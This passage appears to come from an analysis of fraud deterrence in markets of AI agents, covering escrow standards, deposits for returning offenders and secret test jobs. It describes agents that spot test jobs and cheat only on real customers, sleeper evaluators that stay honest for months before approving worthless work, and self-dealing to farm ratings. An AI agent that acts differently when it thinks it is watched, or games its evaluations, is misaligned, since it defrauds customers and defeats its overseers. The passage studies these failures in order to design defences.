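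An attacker that held honest payments could still build a reputation without paying for it in advance, by forwarding real traffic. The target quickly cut the attacker off once it misbehaved. By then the extra traffic had brought in more than the attack cost, and the target's revenue was 84% above normal.

If an attacker blocks a chain of nodes, the system compensates only the last one. A developer who signs as Clara noted in the discussion of the 2024 results that the payment covers only two weeks of damage. An attacker who values the disruption more than the cost can still go ahead.

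Some attackers also keep their reputation by making their payments fail quickly instead of staying open, so the target has no delay to blame them for. The developers address this with a small fee on every attempt, whether or not the payment succeeds.

The same principle is harder to apply to a market. A Lightning node can use its recent revenue to estimate what a blocked channel will cost, but a buyer who hires an agent to audit a financial program could lose far more than the agent has ever earned.

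### Payment after the work is done

Escrow protects a buyer's payment even if the seller has a bad record. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for AI agents to use escrow on a blockchain. The client locks the payment in a program, and the provider submits its work. An evaluator chosen at the start then approves the work, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If there is no decision by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

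This arrangement prevents a provider from taking the fee and disappearing. A market could therefore let an offender start working again without waiting for its score to recover, as long as the fee is all the client can lose.

The amount held in escrow is often less than the agent could take. In one of the standard's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. An optional add-on passes the client's money to the agent when the job begins, but the escrow holds only the service fee. If the agent receives $10,000 to exchange for a $20 fee and never returns the money, the client gets back only the $20 after the deadline.

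The evaluator can also cheat. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that a provider might bribe the evaluator or secretly own it. An attacker could run many evaluators to improve the chances that one of them is chosen. The client can act as evaluator instead, but could then reject good work and keep a copy. The standard has no appeals, so the provider could not recover its fee.

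Crapis and colleagues recommend using reputation or stakes to keep evaluators honest on valuable jobs. An evaluator with a good reputation could still be a sleeper that judges work honestly for months, then approves worthless work on a $100,000 job.

They also recommend turning each job's outcome into a rating in registries such as those of ERC-8004. An operator could exploit this by using separate wallets as client and provider and acting as its own evaluator. It could send the same $1,000 through a hundred fake jobs and collect a hundred good ratings backed by real payments. It would get all the money back except for network charges and any platform fee.

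### Letting an offender back in stages

A market could also let an offender return with a low limit on its open sales, which rises as the offender pays more. Suppose the offender pays $10 to return and then 10% of every sale that a buyer confirms. The total value of its open sales cannot exceed what it has paid since the offence, so the limit rises by 10% each time it sells up to the limit and delivers everything.

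| Honest rounds completed | Honest sales since the offence | Total paid, which is also the most it can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 |
| 10 | $159 | $26 |
| 25 | $983 | $108 |
| 49 | $10,572 | $1,067 |

A seller that cheats can't recover more than it has paid in, whichever round it chooses. It then has to start again at $10, so repeating the cycle brings no profit from fraud. The limit has to cover all open sales together, because a seller with a separate $1,000 limit on each sale could take $20,000 from 20 buyers before the first complaint.

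A seller that has been honest for 49 rounds may still decide to cheat. It can't recover the $1,067 it has paid in fees, so it now gains by stealing another $1,067 and leaving. The market could avoid this by holding the 10% as a deposit, which would always cover the largest possible theft, instead of keeping it as a fee. A seller that left with no open complaints would get the deposit back, and a cheat would forfeit it to the victims.

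Newcomers would need the same limit, or an offender could return under another name. If buyers take 14 days to confirm a sale, newcomers would wait 49 rounds, or nearly two years, for larger deals. If buyers can check the work within a day, the wait would be seven weeks. Raising the deposit to 20% would cut the wait to 26 rounds, but a seller with a 25% profit margin would have little cash left to run its business.

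Accidents would matter less if sellers split each round's sale into smaller ones. A seller that makes one sale per round and fails 1% of the time has a 39% chance of an accident within 49 rounds, and the first one would cost it the whole deposit. If it made ten equal sales per round, it would have more accidents, but each would cost only a tenth of its limit.

### Unannounced tests

Markets needn't wait for customers to complain. They can inspect a random sample of finished jobs, or send fake customers to test an agent. If the agent doesn't know which jobs the market will check, cheating doesn't pay when

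$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{loss if detected} \;>\; \text{gain from cheating}$$

If a fraud gains $40 and detection costs the agent $1,000, the market needs to check slightly more than 4% of jobs, provided that each check reveals any fraud. But if the agent can replace its identity for $130, detection costs it only that much, and the market has to check 31% of jobs. At $20 per check, the average cost of checking rises from $0.80 to about $6 per job.

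A stake increases the agent's loss, but it too depends on detection. If every theft came to light, the departing agent described earlier would need a stake equal to 66% of the business that customers had entrusted to it. If only half of thefts came to light, it would need about 136%.

Tests can also provide evidence about agents that customers avoid. In Cairn's simulations, strict filtering left almost no new ratings for identifying liars. A market could send test jobs to the avoided agents without putting a real customer at risk.

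Test jobs work poorly if agents can recognise them. Suppose a share *t* of all jobs are tests, and an agent recognises a share *r* of the tests and never mistakes a real job for one. The chance that a job it believes to be real is actually a test is

$$\frac{t\,(1-r)}{1-t\,r}$$

If 5% of jobs are tests and the agent recognises 80% of them, a job that looks real to the agent has only about a 1% chance of being a test. Cheating on such a job has an expected cost of about $10, well below the $40 gain. The market would have to make more than 17% of all jobs tests to deter the agent.

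If the agent recognises every test, no number of tests will deter it. The tests may even help it cheat. If their results count towards a Beta score with a threshold of 0.9, passing nine tests makes up for one fraud against a real customer.

The market can avoid this problem by inspecting real jobs, chosen only after the agent has finished them. The agent then has no fake customer to recognise, but it can still cheat in ways that inspectors are likely to miss.

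*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes secret tests for AI agents. The tests would send agents harmful requests in separate sessions, after a few turns of realistic conversation, and score how well they refuse. They wouldn't directly measure whether an agent delivers what customers pay for.

Stone would replace some of the test questions each month so that agents can't memorise them. But the tests take place outside paid work, so an agent that can tell whether a customer is paying could recognise them. Stone plans to add tests to ordinary sessions later, but only for operators that agree.

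The proposal also publishes the threshold for mandatory testing, which is 25 transactions or 50 work sessions in 90 days, or a single transaction of at least $5,000. Stone counts all of an operator's agents together, so an operator can't avoid testing by spreading work among them. But an operator could complete 24 transactions of $4,999 each, worth almost $120,000, without triggering any tests, and could do so again by opening a second account.

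Test results would stop counting after 90 days, so an agent could recover from a failed test by waiting. The proposal also has an escrow multiplier that falls from 1 to as little as 0.25 as an agent's overall score rises. If markets used the multiplier to reduce the money held in escrow, there would be the least protection against a sleeper when its record was at its best.
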